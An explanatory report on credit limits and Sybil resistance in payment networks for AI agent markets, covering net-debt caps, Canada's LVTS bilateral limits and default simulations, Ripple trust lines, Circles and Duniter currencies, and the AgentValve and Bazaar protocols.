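Markets of AI agents may well have mostly one-way demand. A research agent, for example, buys data, computing time and answers from other models, while its principal's income comes from human customers. Services such as price feeds and code checkers have little reason to buy anything from the agent. Larger limits would only delay the point at which it runs out of credit.

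The usual remedy is to settle debts in ordinary money from time to time. Pickhardt assumes that each payment exceeding the limits needs one transaction outside the network. If a share ρ of payments exceeds them, the network can process 1/ρ payments per outside transaction, or 20 at a 5% failure rate. In simulations where part of the demand ran only one way, the 2018 routing method of Sivaraman and colleagues achieved seven to eight payments per blockchain transaction.

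With steady one-way trade, a credit limit works like a cap on an unpaid bill. An agent that spends $2 a day under a $10 limit has to settle at least every five days. The limit still protects the lender, but the network no longer replaces money. If the buyer pays in advance, as in x402, each satisfactory delivery clears what the seller owes the buyer and restores the limit, so trade can continue without separate settlement.

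### Capping what an agent owes in total

A bilateral limit caps what a borrower can owe one lender, regardless of the borrower's other debts. If ten lenders each let A owe them $8, A can owe $80 in total, which may be far more than it can repay. In *Liquidity in Credit Networks with Constrained Agents*, Ramseyer, Goel and Mazières (2020) add a cap on A's net debt, which is the total A owes minus the total others owe A.

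They give A an imaginary second account, linked only to A itself. The room on that link equals the cap. All of A's purchases start from the imaginary account, and all of its sales end there. If the cap is $20, the link has no room left once A has borrowed $20, and A's next purchase fails even though its lenders would together allow another $60. Payments that A only passes on for others don't go through the imaginary account, so A can still act as an intermediary.

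With these imaginary accounts added, the network is an ordinary credit network in which only the imaginary accounts trade. The choice of route therefore still has no effect, and under symmetric demand the network still spends equal time in each class of states. But the equivalence with random sets of links no longer holds, so the proof by Goel and colleagues does not apply here.

The cap applies to net debt, so it bounds the loss to the rest of the network as a whole. The bilateral limits are still needed to bound each lender's loss. For example, A could owe its lenders $30 while others owe A $10, and still be within a $20 cap. If A then vanished, the lenders would lose $30, and A's debtors might never have to pay their $10.

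Lenders may also want to cap the net debt of a group, such as five agents with the same principal, because its members are likely to default together. Ramseyer and colleagues know of no similar construction for groups, but the cap is easy to check because a group's net debt depends only on its members' total room. They proved that any rule based only on these totals preserves the same properties. The rule "B may borrow from C only while it owes D less than $5" doesn't qualify, because the debt on a single link depends on the routes that earlier payments took.

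A group cap is hard to enforce in an open market because somebody must know which accounts belong together and track their combined debt. An attacker with Sybil identities will try to hide the links between those accounts.

Total caps block some additional payments, but sometimes only a few. In a star whose links have capacity 10, about 17% of payments between two outer members fail. If a cap also holds the centre's net position at the midpoint of its range, the failure rate is between 9% and 20%. Ramseyer and colleagues show that a network behaves exactly like such a star, however its links are arranged, if the caps keep each member's net position within a range whose width h equals the network's expansion. The failure rate for every pair is then between 1/(h + 1) and 2/h, or between 4.8% and 10% when h is 20. Without caps, the 10% limit is guaranteed only for the average over pairs. Pairs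 whose payments failed less often than this may lose some trade under caps.

Caps can also make extra credit harmful. In one example, four members each have a link of capacity 1 to a centre with a fixed position, and a payment between any two of them succeeds a third of the time. If two members open a direct link of capacity 10, the success rate between the other two falls to 26%. Goel and colleagues had conjectured that, in a network without caps, a new link never lowers the success rate between other members, but could not prove it.

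### Which links participants choose to open

In their 2015 paper, Dandekar and colleagues let self-interested participants choose the credit limits, which so far have been fixed from outside. Each participant decides once how much credit to extend to each of the others. It then gains from every purchase that goes through and loses when one of its borrowers defaults. An outcome is stable (a Nash equilibrium) if no participant could do better by changing only its own lending.

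In the most favourable case, trusted partners pose no default risk to each other and trade only directly. Every stable outcome is then the best possible one for the group, provided that larger payments are no more common than smaller ones. The success rate on a link depends on the sum of its two limits, so credit that B extends to C helps both equally, and B has no reason to withhold it.

Once payments can pass through intermediaries, this no longer holds. Take four participants in a line, A, B, D and E, each with $1 of credit to give to its neighbours. A and E want to trade with each other much more often than A and B do, or D and E. The network is stable when A and B lend to each other and D and E do the same, with no credit between B and D. Two thirds of the payments within each pair then succeed, but A and E can never trade. If B moved its $1 of credit from A to D, a sixth of the payments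 between A and E would succeed, but B's success rate with A would fall from two thirds to a half. B earns nothing from passing on payments, so it keeps its credit with A. If A and E want to trade 100 times as often as each pair does, the best network is worth about 13 times as much as the stable one, and this ratio has no upper limit. A fee for intermediaries might persuade B to lend to D, but the model doesn't include one.

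In another version of the model, default probabilities are public and each participant must lend a fixed amount to exactly one other. The stable outcomes in large networks are stars. The best star has the safest participant in the centre, but a star around a riskier one can also be stable, because a member that alone switched its lending to a safer participant would reach most of the others through one more link. Slightly more of its payments would then fail, which can outweigh the lower risk of default. The loss from a badly chosen centre can grow without limit as the network grows, but the group arrives at the best network if everyone lends to the participant least likely to default.

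For less restricted cases, Dandekar and colleagues simulated 61 agents who chose among 32 simple lending strategies, such as lending to the safest agents or to those they expected to buy from most. They tested 12 settings, each combining an average default rate of 10%, 33% or 50%, an average gain to the buyer of 10% or 50% of the price, and either public or private information about default risk. With private information, agents knew much more about those close to them in a social network than about others.

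In eight of the 12 settings, a network with no lending was stable. The exceptions were the four settings with large gains and a default rate of 10% or 33%. When gains were large, the networks that formed captured most of the value of the best outcome the researchers found. When gains were small, networks produced little value or did not form. Star-shaped networks appeared only with public information, because agents with private information could not agree on a safe centre.

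Open markets of AI agents look more like the settings with private information, because an agent knows little about counterparties it has not dealt with. In those settings, when buyers gained only 10% on a purchase, credit networks formed at a 10% default rate but not at 33% or 50%.

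## Canada's Large Value Transfer System: bilateral credit limits between banks

From 1999 to 2021, Canadian banks relied on bilateral credit limits for most of their large payments to one another. They made these payments through the Large Value Transfer System (LVTS). Payments Canada, which Parliament created to run the national payment systems, operated it. Conditions for such a system were close to ideal because it had few members, they knew each other well, and a default was very unlikely. For most of 2004, only thirteen financial institutions and the central bank, the Bank of Canada, took part.

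*Behaviour in the Canadian large-value payment system* (Chaudhry, Kosse and Sondergard, 2021) reports that LVTS carried about 40,000 payments a day in 2019, worth $189 billion in total (all LVTS figures are in Canadian dollars). Every ten days, it moved an amount equal to Canada's annual GDP. In mid-2026, x402 carried about ten times as many payments a day, but their total value was a tiny fraction of LVTS's.

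### Two payment streams

A bank could send each payment through either of two streams. In one, called Tranche 1, it first pledged collateral, mostly government and highly rated corporate bonds, to the central bank. It could then send payments as long as its net debt in this stream stayed below the value of the collateral. If the bank failed, its own collateral covered the debt and no other bank lost anything.

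In Tranche 2, banks gave each other credit. Every morning, each bank decided how much each of the others could owe it that day. Banks had to pledge much less collateral than in Tranche 1. According to *The Impact of Unanticipated Defaults in Canada's Large Value Transfer System* (McVanel, 2005), about 88% of the value of payments went through Tranche 2.

In both streams a payment was final as soon as it passed the checks, but the banks settled only in the evening, when each paid or received its net balance for the day. If a bank failed before then, the payments it had already sent remained final, and somebody had to cover what it owed.

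### The rules for Tranche 2

The Government of Canada's *By-law No. 7 Respecting the Large Value Transfer System* (2001) lays down the rules. In order, they worked like this:

1. Each bank set a limit for each of the others. Nobody had to grant one, and a limit that a bank did not set counted as zero.
2. Payments Canada added up the limits that each bank had received and multiplied the sum by a fixed percentage, the same for every bank. This gave the bank's debt cap, the most it could owe all the others together.
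3. Each bank pledged collateral equal to the same percentage of the largest limit it had granted to any single bank.
4. A payment went through only if the sender stayed within both the recipient's limit for it and its own debt cap.
5. If a bank could not pay what it owed in the evening, the Bank of Canada seized its collateral. Any shortfall fell on the banks that had granted it credit, in proportion to the largest limit each had granted it at any time that day.

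With limit(u, v) again as the most that u will let v owe it, and θ as the fixed percentage, the three calculations for bank i are:

debt cap of i = θ × Σ limit(j, i)

collateral of i = θ × the largest limit(i, j)

loss of j if i defaults = shortfall × limit(j, i) / Σ limit(k, i)

The percentage θ allows for netting. A bank that pays some members usually receives money from others, so it rarely owes every member the maximum at once.

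The Bank of Canada also granted each bank a limit, but it set this limit by formula, at 5% of the total that the others had granted. It therefore took on just under 5% of any shortfall without making a judgement of its own.

### One default among four banks

Suppose four banks, W, X, Y and Z, use the system, θ is 25%, and the central bank grants no limits. The table shows the limits they set, in millions of dollars.

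| | For W | For X | For Y | For Z | Collateral pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W's limits | – | 800 | 600 | 400 | 200 |
| X's limits | 800 | – | 400 | 300 | 200 |
| Y's limits | 400 | 400 | – | 100 | 100 |
| Z's limits | 240 | 200 | 160 | – | 60 |
| Sum of limits received | 1,440 | 1,400 | 1,160 | 800 | |
| Debt cap | 360 | 350 | 290 | 200 | |

During the day Z sends $180 million to customers of X and receives nothing. This is within X's $300 million limit and Z's $200 million debt cap. Then the regulator closes Z. The central bank seizes Z's $60 million of collateral, which leaves a shortfall of $120 million. W granted half of Z's credit, so it pays $60 million. X pays $45 million and Y $15 million.

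Under the LVTS rules, W loses the most because it granted Z the largest limit, even though Z paid it nothing that day. In an ordinary credit network, X would have borne the whole loss because it received all of Z's payments. Each bank's loss is capped, because Z could owe at most 25% of the limits it had received. W could therefore lose at most 25% of its $400 million limit, or $100 million.

McVanel proved that the survivors' collateral always covers a single default. Each survivor has pledged 25% of the largest credit limit it granted to any bank, which is at least 25% of the limit it granted to the defaulter. Together, these pledges equal or exceed the defaulter's debt cap.

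The proof does not cover two defaults on the same day, because one pledge backed all the limits a bank granted. Suppose W had granted $800 million each to two banks that failed together, and its share of each shortfall was $150 million. W would owe $300 million but pay only the $200 million it had pledged, and the Bank of Canada, which guaranteed settlement, would pay the other $100 million. LVTS thus limited its members' maximum loss more than an ordinary credit network would, by passing the rest of the loss to the central bank.

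### Whether the banks watched each other

The banks chose their limits freely and bore the losses from bad choices. McVanel argues that this gave them reason to keep each limit to a loss they could manage and to cut it if the other bank looked financially weak. They could cut a limit at any time without warning. A cut during the day stopped the other bank from running up more debt, but it did not reduce the lender's share of a shortfall, which depended on the largest limit it had set that day. To reduce that share, a bank had to spot trouble before it set its morning limits.

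The evidence that banks set lower limits when they feared a default is indirect. Chaudhry and colleagues reasoned that a nervous bank would set low limits in the morning and raise them only when a payment required it. These increases were largest in 2007 and 2008, and the share of payments in Tranche 2 fell sharply several times during the financial crisis. However, the increases had begun to grow in May 2005, well before the crisis, so fear of default cannot fully explain them.

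When the pandemic began in 2020, the banks did not lower their morning limits. Chaudhry and colleagues conclude that the banks did not consider each other any riskier. The banks may also have kept their limits out of habit, since they could let the previous day's limits stand.

A bank that knew another was in trouble might also have kept lending to it. *What To Do about Bilateral Credit Limits in the LVTS* (O'Connor and Caldwell, 2008) models two healthy banks and a third that everyone expects the regulator to close soon. If a healthy bank sets its limit for the third to zero, the third can no longer send it payments through Tranche 2. The healthy bank then loses incoming money it would have used for its own payments, and must borrow more or pay late.

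The risk of keeping the limit open is small by comparison. Regulators would most likely close the bank overnight, when it owes the system nothing. If the chance of a $60 million loss on a given day is one in 100,000, the expected loss is $600. A bank that would spend more than that on extra borrowing does better to leave its limit open. O'Connor and Caldwell found that both healthy banks may rationally leave their limits open, and this can be the best outcome for them, but under other costs and risks both close their limits.

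Payments Canada's *Procyclicality and risk-based access* (2019), which uses data from 2005 to 2016, similarly suggests that members may have valued the shared credit most in times of stress, when ready money was scarce. Creditors who bear the losses therefore have a reason to watch borrowers, but they will not always cut credit in response to what they learn.

### Simulated defaults

McVanel tested whether the banks could bear the losses their limits allowed. She used actual payments, limits and collateral from 170 business days in 2004, when LVTS carried about $130 billion a day. For each of the 13 institutions on each day, she found the moment when it owed the most and assumed the regulator closed it then without warning. She then divided any shortfall among the others under the LVTS rules.

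Of the 2,210 cases, 1,026 produced a shortfall. The average loss to a survivor was 0.35% of its core capital, the shareholders' funds that absorb a bank's losses first. The worst loss took a third of one bank's capital, but that bank still had more than its supervisor required, so no default caused a second one. Smaller banks took on about four times as much risk as large ones relative to their assets.

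Zhang and Hossfeld (2010), in *Losses from Simulated Defaults in Canada's Large Value Transfer System*, repeated the exercise for 253 days in 2007 and 2008, with 14 institutions. They also simulated every pair of institutions failing on the same day.

| | McVanel, one default | Zhang and Hossfeld, one default | Zhang and Hossfeld, two defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated cases | 2,210 | 3,542 | 46,046 |
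| Average shortfall | $210 million | $386 million | $796 million |
| Largest shortfall | $2.9 billion | $3.6 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Average share paid by a survivor | $16 million | $28 million | $58 million |
| Largest share paid by a survivor | $754 million | $829 million | $1.0 billion |
| Largest share relative to core capital | 33% | 17% | 21% |

In simulations of two banks defaulting on the same day, the Bank of Canada had to honour its guarantee for 3.5% of the pairs. Its extra payment averaged $3.3 million across all pairs but exceeded $1 billion for the worst one. The 3.5% doesn't measure how often two banks would actually fail on the same day.

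Zhang and Hossfeld also found a loss that the limits did not cap. Banks could pledge bonds and notes that other members had issued, and these might become worthless if the issuer failed. On that assumption, the average loss to a survivor in a single default almost doubled, from $28 million to $55 million. One small bank had more than half of its collateral in such securities. Its worst loss was 8.7% of its capital from sharing shortfalls alone, and 18.5% with the worthless collateral included.

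McVanel believes her results overstate the likely losses, because regulators would avoid closing a bank during the day, the other banks would often see trouble coming, and creditors of failed Canadian banks have typically recovered 70% to 80% of their money. But she used the debts that banks actually ran up, which could understate the losses. The average shortfall was only 18% of the maximum that the limits allowed, and a bank facing a run by its depositors could have come much closer to that maximum.

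### How much collateral the limits saved

If 13 banks all set the same limit for each other, each can owe 12 times the collateral it pledges. In practice, limits were unequal and banks seldom used all their credit, so the actual saving in collateral was much smaller.

In Zhang and Hossfeld's simulations of a single default, a bank's largest debt of the day exceeded its required collateral by $386 million on average, counting banks with enough collateral as zero. As a rough estimate, 14 banks would have needed about $5.4 billion in extra collateral a day to cover their own debts in full. Most banks pledged more than the rules required, so they already had some of this extra collateral at the central bank.

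A Bank of Canada study, *Liquidity usage and payment delay estimates*, compared LVTS with a basic version of Lynx, its planned, fully covered replacement. Banks had pledged $14.6 billion in LVTS. If they started the day with about the same amount in Lynx, they would end up using $17.3 billion, and payments would be delayed by 28 minutes on average. By this estimate, the limits reduced the liquidity banks needed by about $2.7 billion and avoided that delay.

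Lynx needed less money than LVTS to settle the same value of payments, at least in its first months. Its software queues less urgent payments and looks for ones that offset each other, so two banks that owe each other similar amounts can settle with little money and no credit. Queued payments waited 27 minutes on average. Anyone who could wait could therefore get much of the savings that credit limits provided without using credit, but an AI agent in the middle of a task often can't wait.

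### What replaced the system

Lynx took over from LVTS on 30 August 2021. A bank can now send a payment only if it has the full amount in its account at the central bank. The money can come from overnight deposits, incoming payments or a loan against collateral. The Canada Gazette's *Canadian Payments Association By-law No. 9* (2021) kept LVTS as a backup for some months, but required all its bilateral credit limits to be zero once Lynx was running.

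According to the government's statement with the by-law, the new design was meant to reduce systemic risk. Under LVTS, surviving banks might have had to pay for a failed one, with the Bank of Canada as guarantor. In Lynx, each institution covers its own payments in full. Pilbauer and Leung, in *The Formalities and Informalities of Risk*, write for Payments Canada that the design followed direction from the Bank of Canada and was part of an effort to meet global standards. The Bank of Canada (2021) has since supervised Lynx under those standards. The official objection was to shared losses and the public guarantee, and these accounts contain no criticism of how the banks set their limits.

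Lynx still has an optional bilateral limit, but for a different purpose. Payments Canada's *Lynx Disclosure* (2025) explains that a bank can cap how much more it sends to another bank than it has received from that bank. This "net send limit" keeps the bank from running short of money while others hold back their payments. It does not limit credit losses, because Lynx creates no debts between members.

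### What differs for AI agents

LVTS members were supervised institutions with accounts at the central bank, so none could join under many names. Payments Canada also kept companies under common ownership from joining separately. Its *Lynx Policy Framework* (2019) explains that separate membership would have increased the risk to the other members and the Bank of Canada.

The loss-sharing rule would be easy to abuse if members' identities were unknown. Suppose Z creates a Sybil identity that grants Z a limit of $7.2 billion. Z's debt cap rises from $200 million to $2 billion, so it can borrow the full amount that W, X and Y each allow, a total of $800 million. After Z defaults and loses its $60 million of collateral, the shortfall is $740 million. The Sybil is responsible for 90% of this but pays nothing, so the honest banks lose the full $740 million. Without the Sybil, they could have lost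 at most $140 million. LVTS prevented this by requiring collateral: the Sybil would have had to pledge $1.8 billion before granting such a limit. A network of agents that copied the debt caps and loss sharing but not the collateral would be protected only by the individual limits.

A dishonest agent would also default differently from a bank. Regulators try to close a failing bank overnight, when it owes nothing, whereas a fraudster would borrow as much as possible and then disappear. The average losses in the simulations are therefore a poor guide to losses among agents, and lenders should expect to lose the full amount their limits allow.

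Monitoring is also harder for agents to pay for. A bank with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake can employ people to study a dozen counterparties, all of which a regulator also inspects. An agent that risks $8 on a stranger can't spend much on finding out who the stranger is.

LVTS could guarantee that every payment was final because the Bank of Canada would cover any loss that exceeded the members' collateral. Agents have no central bank to do this, so when several default together, their lenders bear the whole loss unless someone has set aside a reserve.

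## Ripple and Circles: credit lines and self-minted money in public use

LVTS had about a dozen supervised members. Ripple and Circles are closer to an open market of AI agents because they are open to the public and one person can control many accounts in either. Both let users decide whose promises to accept. However, Ripple's credit lines had no upper limit unless the user set one, and Circles removed the option to set a limit.

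### Ripple's trust lines

In 2004 the programmer Ryan Fugger proposed a payment network built on IOUs between people who know each other. Users would decide how much credit to give each friend, and strangers would pay one another through chains of friends. Jed McCaleb, David Schwartz and Arthur Britto began work on a blockchain system in 2011 and released it the next year. They first called it Ripple, and it is now called the XRP Ledger.

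A link in this network is called a trust line. It records how much an issuer owes a holder and the most the holder will let the issuer owe. The ledger also has its own currency, XRP, which is nobody's debt and needs no trust line.

Few users lent to their friends as Fugger had imagined. Most opened a trust line to a gateway, a business such as Bitstamp or GateHub that takes deposits and issues IOUs for them, much as a bank does. In an example from *Mind Your Credit* (Moreno-Sanchez, Modi and colleagues, 2017), Alice wants to pay Edward $1. She has an IOU from Bitstamp, he accepts IOUs from GateHub, and a third user, Charles, holds both kinds.

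| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bitstamp owes Alice | $1 | $0 |
| Bitstamp owes Charles | $100 | $101 |
| GateHub owes Charles | $50 | $49 |
| GateHub owes Edward | $5 | $6 |

Charles still has $150, but Bitstamp now owes him a little more of it. Nobody asked him. Ripple users call this shift "rippling".

### Dependence on a few gateways

Moreno-Sanchez and colleagues downloaded the public record of 29.4 million transactions from January 2013 to August 2017. They analysed the 8.5 million that needed a chain of credit between wallets (accounts) still in the network at the end of that period. Most of the others were direct payments in XRP. In August 2017 the connected part of the network had 181,233 wallets and 352,420 credit links, and the researchers identified 101 gateways.

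The network was star-shaped, with gateways at the center, which made it easy to pay. In a random sample of 10,000 pairs of wallets, the credit in the middle of the network was sufficient for 93%, so the most that one wallet in these pairs could pay the other depended only on the two wallets' own links.

However, most users depended on a few businesses, known as gateways. The failure of as few as ten gateways could have cut off about 112,000 wallets, or 62% of the total. Their owners couldn't have spent the more than $42 million they held in gateway IOUs through the network, though they might still have recovered it, because a gateway that leaves the network can still pay out deposits. The other 65,000 or so wallets formed a core that stayed well connected even without its largest members.

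When the gateway PayRoutes failed and stopped answering messages, 621 wallets were left with about $4.9 million of its IOUs that they could neither spend in full nor redeem. Their real losses were probably much smaller. In October 2016, 51 of these wallets acquired about $12,000 of PayRoutes IOUs for 12,000 XRP and 300 yuan, then worth less than $200 in total. At that price, the sellers probably already doubted that PayRoutes would pay. Moreno-Sanchez and colleagues found similar bargains throughout the network's history.

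When another gateway, DividendRippler, closed, it first told its customers to withdraw their money. Only about $1,000 remained stuck, spread over 665 wallets.

### Losses that Ripple users did not choose

The loss bound of credit networks did not protect Ripple users who kept the default credit limit, which was infinite. Their potential losses depended on what they held.

Suppose Charles sets no limit on how much Bitstamp can owe him, and rumours spread that Bitstamp is about to fail. Other holders of Bitstamp IOUs can route payments through him until they have swapped all his GateHub IOUs for Bitstamp ones, leaving him with $150 owed by Bitstamp. If he had set a $100 limit, even Alice's $1 payment could not have passed through him, because Bitstamp already owed him $100.

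Developers added a setting that blocks rippling in December 2013 and switched it on by default in March 2015. In August 2017, more than 11,000 wallets that did not belong to known gateways still allowed rippling, and they had more than $13 million in gateway IOUs at risk. Empty trust lines added to the risk. A user who holds no Bitstamp IOUs but has left a $1,000 limit open can have up to $1,000 of better IOUs replaced with Bitstamp's. Moreno-Sanchez and colleagues advise users to set the limits on empty lines to zero.

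Credit limits also gave no protection against bad prices. Some users, known as market makers, post standing offers to exchange one currency for another. Between mid-July and mid-August 2017, the price of bitcoin in XRP more than doubled, and 84 wallets gained more than $4.5 million by using outdated offers.

These figures are more than nine years old. The company Ripple has used trust lines since December 2024 for its own dollar token, RLUSD. In 2025, the ledger added a type of token that works without trust lines. It cannot ripple, but its holders can't set a limit for the issuer.

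### How Circles creates money

Martin Köppelmann conceived Circles in 2014, and a cooperative launched the first version in 2020. According to Gnosis' *Circles V2*, the current version has run on the Gnosis blockchain since October 2024. Under its rules, set out by Köppelmann, Boes and Ernst in *Circles*, each person issues their own currency at a rate of one coin (CRC) per hour, and all balances shrink by 7% a year.

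A person who starts with 10,000 CRC and neither spends nor earns anything has about 17,800 a year later, made up of 9,300 old coins and about 8,500 new ones. Starting from zero, the balance after t years is

balance = 120,804 × (1 − 0.93^t).

A Circles account mints 24 CRC a day while its existing balance decays, which gives about 62,000 CRC after ten years. After about 80 years, the balance reaches 120,804 CRC and stops growing, because the decay then removes as many coins each day as the account mints. The decay is meant to let people who join late catch up with those who joined early.

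Circles keeps each person's coins distinct because, if all coins were interchangeable, a person with two accounts would earn twice as much as everyone else. Trust between people determines which coins they can exchange. If B trusts A, anyone who holds A's coins can swap them one for one for any coins B holds, at any time and without asking B.

These swaps allow payments between strangers. Suppose A wants to pay 5 CRC to C, who trusts B but not A. A swaps five of its own coins for five of B's and gives those to C. For longer chains, software finds a route by solving a maximum-flow problem, as in a credit network. AgentValve uses some of the same routing ideas. A payment can fail if the people along the route do not hold the right coins. In an example from Circles' user guide, a user with 8,602 CRC can send only 6,800 to a particular recipient.

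Köppelmann and colleagues want only people to mint CRC. They suggest that AI agents use organisation accounts, which can hold, send and receive CRC but not mint it.

### What fake accounts can take

Suppose B trusts A, and A secretly opens 1,000 more accounts that no honest user trusts. The new accounts together mint 24,000 CRC a day. A can swap its own coins for theirs, but nobody else accepts the fake coins, so A can still bring only the 24 CRC a day from its main account into the honest economy.

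The attack works only if someone trusts the fake accounts directly. Suppose B mistakes 50 of them for neighbours and trusts them all. B holds 500 CRC, of which B minted 300 and C minted 200. After ten hours the 50 accounts have minted 500 coins, which they swap for B's 500 CRC. They then spend that CRC at C's shop, and C accepts it because C trusts B.

B now holds 500 fake coins. Circles guarantees that other people's swaps never reduce the number of trusted coins in an account, and B's balance is still 500 CRC, but Circles does not guarantee what the coins are worth.

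Köppelmann and colleagues prove a limit on such attacks. Let M be the attackers' accounts, F the honest accounts that trust at least one of them, and R everyone else. Nobody in R accepts the attackers' coins, so the attackers can buy from R only with honest coins. If they start with none, they have to get them from F. Hence

the most that M can spend in R ≤ the coins held by F that R accepts.

As in a credit network, the bound does not depend on the number of fake accounts or how much they mint. Circles' *Understanding Personal and Group Currencies* likewise explains that balances limit how much can flow through each connection.

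However, the bound holds only for a single moment. B mints 24 new coins a day, and the attackers can take those too. If B notices only after 30 days, the loss has grown from 500 CRC to 1,220, plus anything customers paid B in the meantime. B can stop the loss by withdrawing trust. The bound also leaves out any goods B sells for fake coins.

C may also lose, although C trusted no fake account. As long as B holds some of its own coins, anyone can swap a fake coin for one, so a B-coin should not sell for more than a fake one. Köppelmann and colleagues prove this more generally: if prices leave no room for riskless profit and everybody holds some of their own coins, a person's currency is worth no more than any currency that person trusts. The B-coins that C accepted in the shop may therefore lose value. The bound does not cover this loss because it applies only to the number of coins.

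According to Circles' documentation, joining also requires an invitation, which costs an existing user 96 CRC and gives the newcomer 48 CRC. A fake account mints 96 CRC in four days, so the fee alone would not deter an attacker who can persuade people to trust the new account.

### Why Circles gave up trust limits

In Circles, a single fake account can take all of B's coins if it has minted enough and B does not notice. If B could set a credit limit of 50 CRC for that account, B would lose at most 50 to it, whether B held 500 CRC or 5,000. Without such a limit, B can reduce the risk only by trusting fewer people, holding fewer coins or keeping savings in a separate account that trusts nobody.

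The first version did allow partial trust. Circles' original whitepaper explains why with an example in which nobody cheats. Twenty-five people trust Alice's currency, but only Alice trusts Bob, who is new. Bob swaps 100 of his coins for 100 of hers. He can now buy from her 25 contacts, while she has coins that only Bob accepts. Alice could prevent this with a trust limit, a cap on the share of her money she is willing to hold in Bob's currency. She might accept 10 of his coins a month at first, and 100 once ten other people trust him.

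These limits caused a practical problem because users had to keep some of their own coins to receive anyone else's. In *Proposal to update the Hub contract*, the developer jaensen (2022) suggested removing this requirement and making trust yes-or-no, so that anyone you trusted could send you all their coins. According to Circles' announcement of version 2, yes-or-no trust with an expiry date replaced the limits.

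Neither text explains why the developers had to remove the limits entirely. A limit of a fixed number of coins for each trusted person, for example, would not have depended on the user's own balance. The developers probably preferred a simpler rule that blocked fewer payments. Version 2 lets users restrict the network through which other people can route their coins, but this does not cap the amount.

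*Grassroots Bonds* (Shapiro, 2026) describes money that people issue themselves, with limits they choose on how much of each other's they accept. Two people who trust each other each mint, say, 100 coins and exchange them. Either can later use the other's coins to buy goods from the issuer, or swap them one for one for any other coins the issuer holds, so coins can travel along chains of trust, as in Circles. But nobody has to accept more of another person's coins than they agreed to. If B has taken 100 of A's coins and A disappears, B loses only those 100, however many more A has minted.

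The one-for-one swaps make it impossible to charge interest on such coins. If B gave A 100 coins for 110 of A's, B could immediately swap 100 back for its own coins and keep ten as profit, leaving A with nothing. Shapiro therefore adds bonds, which holders cannot redeem before a set date, so that a lender could charge a risky borrower more. Shapiro demonstrates a working implementation in a simulated village market with six participants, but work on its security continues.

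### Group currencies

Personal currencies protect people who choose carefully whom to trust, but they make payments complicated. A newcomer's coins are hard to spend, and each payment between strangers needs a chain of people with the right balances. Circles therefore added group currencies. A group decides whose coins it accepts, and anyone can deposit those coins in the group's vault for the same number of group coins. Holders can exchange group coins for any coins in the vault. If Alice's group accepts her coins and Bob accepts the group's, she can pay him without a chain of acquaintances.

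Everyone who holds group coins depends on the group's choice of members. Suppose honest members have deposited 1,000 CRC, and local shops hold the 1,000 group coins issued in return. The group then mistakenly admits 100 fake accounts. Each deposits ten fake coins, and together they receive 1,000 group coins, which they exchange for all the honest coins in the vault. The shops' group coins are now backed only by fake coins, although no shop trusted a fake account.

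If the attackers instead spend their group coins, the vault holds 1,000 honest coins and 1,000 fake ones, with 2,000 group coins in circulation. Whoever redeems first can take the honest coins, and the last holders get worthless fakes. News of the fraud could therefore start a run on the vault.

The damage can also spread beyond the vault. Anyone who trusts the group lets others swap group coins for whatever is in that person's account. The group issues a new coin for every fake coin it accepts, so the attackers can also empty the accounts of everyone who trusts it. All of these people count as fooled in the bound on Sybil attacks. Groups can join other groups, so a careless small group can pass fake coins on to a larger one.

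Köppelmann and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. In their example, a group that admits every account that isn't obviously a bot makes payment very easy but is also easy to attack. A group can protect itself by demanding proof of identity, requiring other collateral, delaying redemptions or capping its total supply. It could also cap how many coins it accepts from each member. With a cap of 20 CRC per member, 100 fake accounts could obtain at most 2,000 group coins, however much they minted. This would bring back a chosen limit, though the group would set it for everybody.

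### Fake accounts in a shared currency

Duniter is software for creating community currencies. Its first currency, the Ğ1, goes further than Circles' groups by using a single kind of coin, and each member receives the same amount of new money. Users have no personal currencies to refuse, so the Ğ1 has to keep fake accounts out altogether.

It does this with a "web of trust", in which members certify other people. Under the licence, they should certify only people they know well enough. An account needs five certifications to join, and no member can give more than 100. The newcomer must also be within five steps of at least 80% of the well-connected members.

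Isenmann (2025), in *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies*, calculates how many fake accounts a group of attackers could create under a simplified version of these rules. In the worst case, the attackers use their certifications as sparingly as possible. Each fake account needs one certification from the level above and gets the other four from fakes on its own level. It can therefore give 96 of its 100 certifications to the next level, and the distance rule allows five levels. If five attackers start with all 500 of their certifications, ten go towards getting the first level started, and the total is

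490 × (1 + 96 + 96² + 96³ + 96⁴) ≈ 42 billion.

Isenmann puts the worst case at about 20 billion, but doesn't state how many certifications the attackers still have. That is far more than the 2,590 members the Ğ1 had in April 2020. However, every well-connected member would first have to certify all the attackers, which is very unlikely if people certify only those they know.

To get a more realistic figure, Isenmann took the network of April 2020, picked 100,000 random groups of five members and calculated how many fakes each group could create with a simple strategy. Most could create about 100, and a few could create about 1,500. A better strategy might produce more, since this one wastes many certifications, but the calculation also ignores the five-day wait between certifications, which would slow a real attack.

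If 100 fake accounts joined the Ğ1's 2,590 members, they would collect 3.7% of all new money, and 1,500 would collect 37%. Everyone who holds the Ğ1 would bear this loss, including members who had never certified a fake account. In Circles, the same fake accounts could spend nothing until somebody trusted them, and the people who trusted them would be the first to lose coins.

Duniter's rules also hold back honest newcomers. Five members on the edge of the network may be too far from the well-connected ones to introduce anybody. Isenmann points out that nobody can tell from the network alone whether five members are honest and introducing real people or are attackers introducing fake ones, so any rule that lets the honest members introduce people also leaves some room for attackers.

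## AgentValve: payment limits for open markets of AI agents

AgentValve is a protocol that Zhang and colleagues proposed in October 2026 for markets where AI agents pay sellers that nobody has vetted. Unlike Ripple's credit lines, its limits involve no debt, because the buyer pays the full price at once. The limits cap how much honest buyers can have at risk with dishonest sellers at any one time. AgentValve is still a prototype, run on a local test version of the Ethereum blockchain.

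### Bazaar, its predecessor

Many of AgentValve's rules come from the system for online marketplaces described in *Bazaar* (Post, Shah and Mislove, 2011). That system is unrelated to the catalogue of paid services that x402's *Bazaar (Discovery Layer)* describes.

Post and colleagues wanted to protect buyers on sites such as eBay, where one fraudster had used 260 accounts and fake praise to steal more than $717,000 from over 5,000 people. eBay's score counted praise for a one-cent picture as much as praise for a laptop. It also left out sales in progress, so a seller with a good record could take payment for many items before the first complaint arrived.

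Bazaar links two accounts once they have completed a sale, and the link's weight is the total value of their successful sales. Before a new sale, the site's operator calculates the maximum flow between buyer and seller. If this is less than the price, the operator flags the sale and can block it or require extra safeguards. Otherwise, the operator holds weight equal to the price along the routes between them until the buyer rates the purchase. A good rating releases the weight and adds a direct link worth the price. A neutral rating, or no rating by the deadline, only releases the weight. A bad rating permanently removes it.

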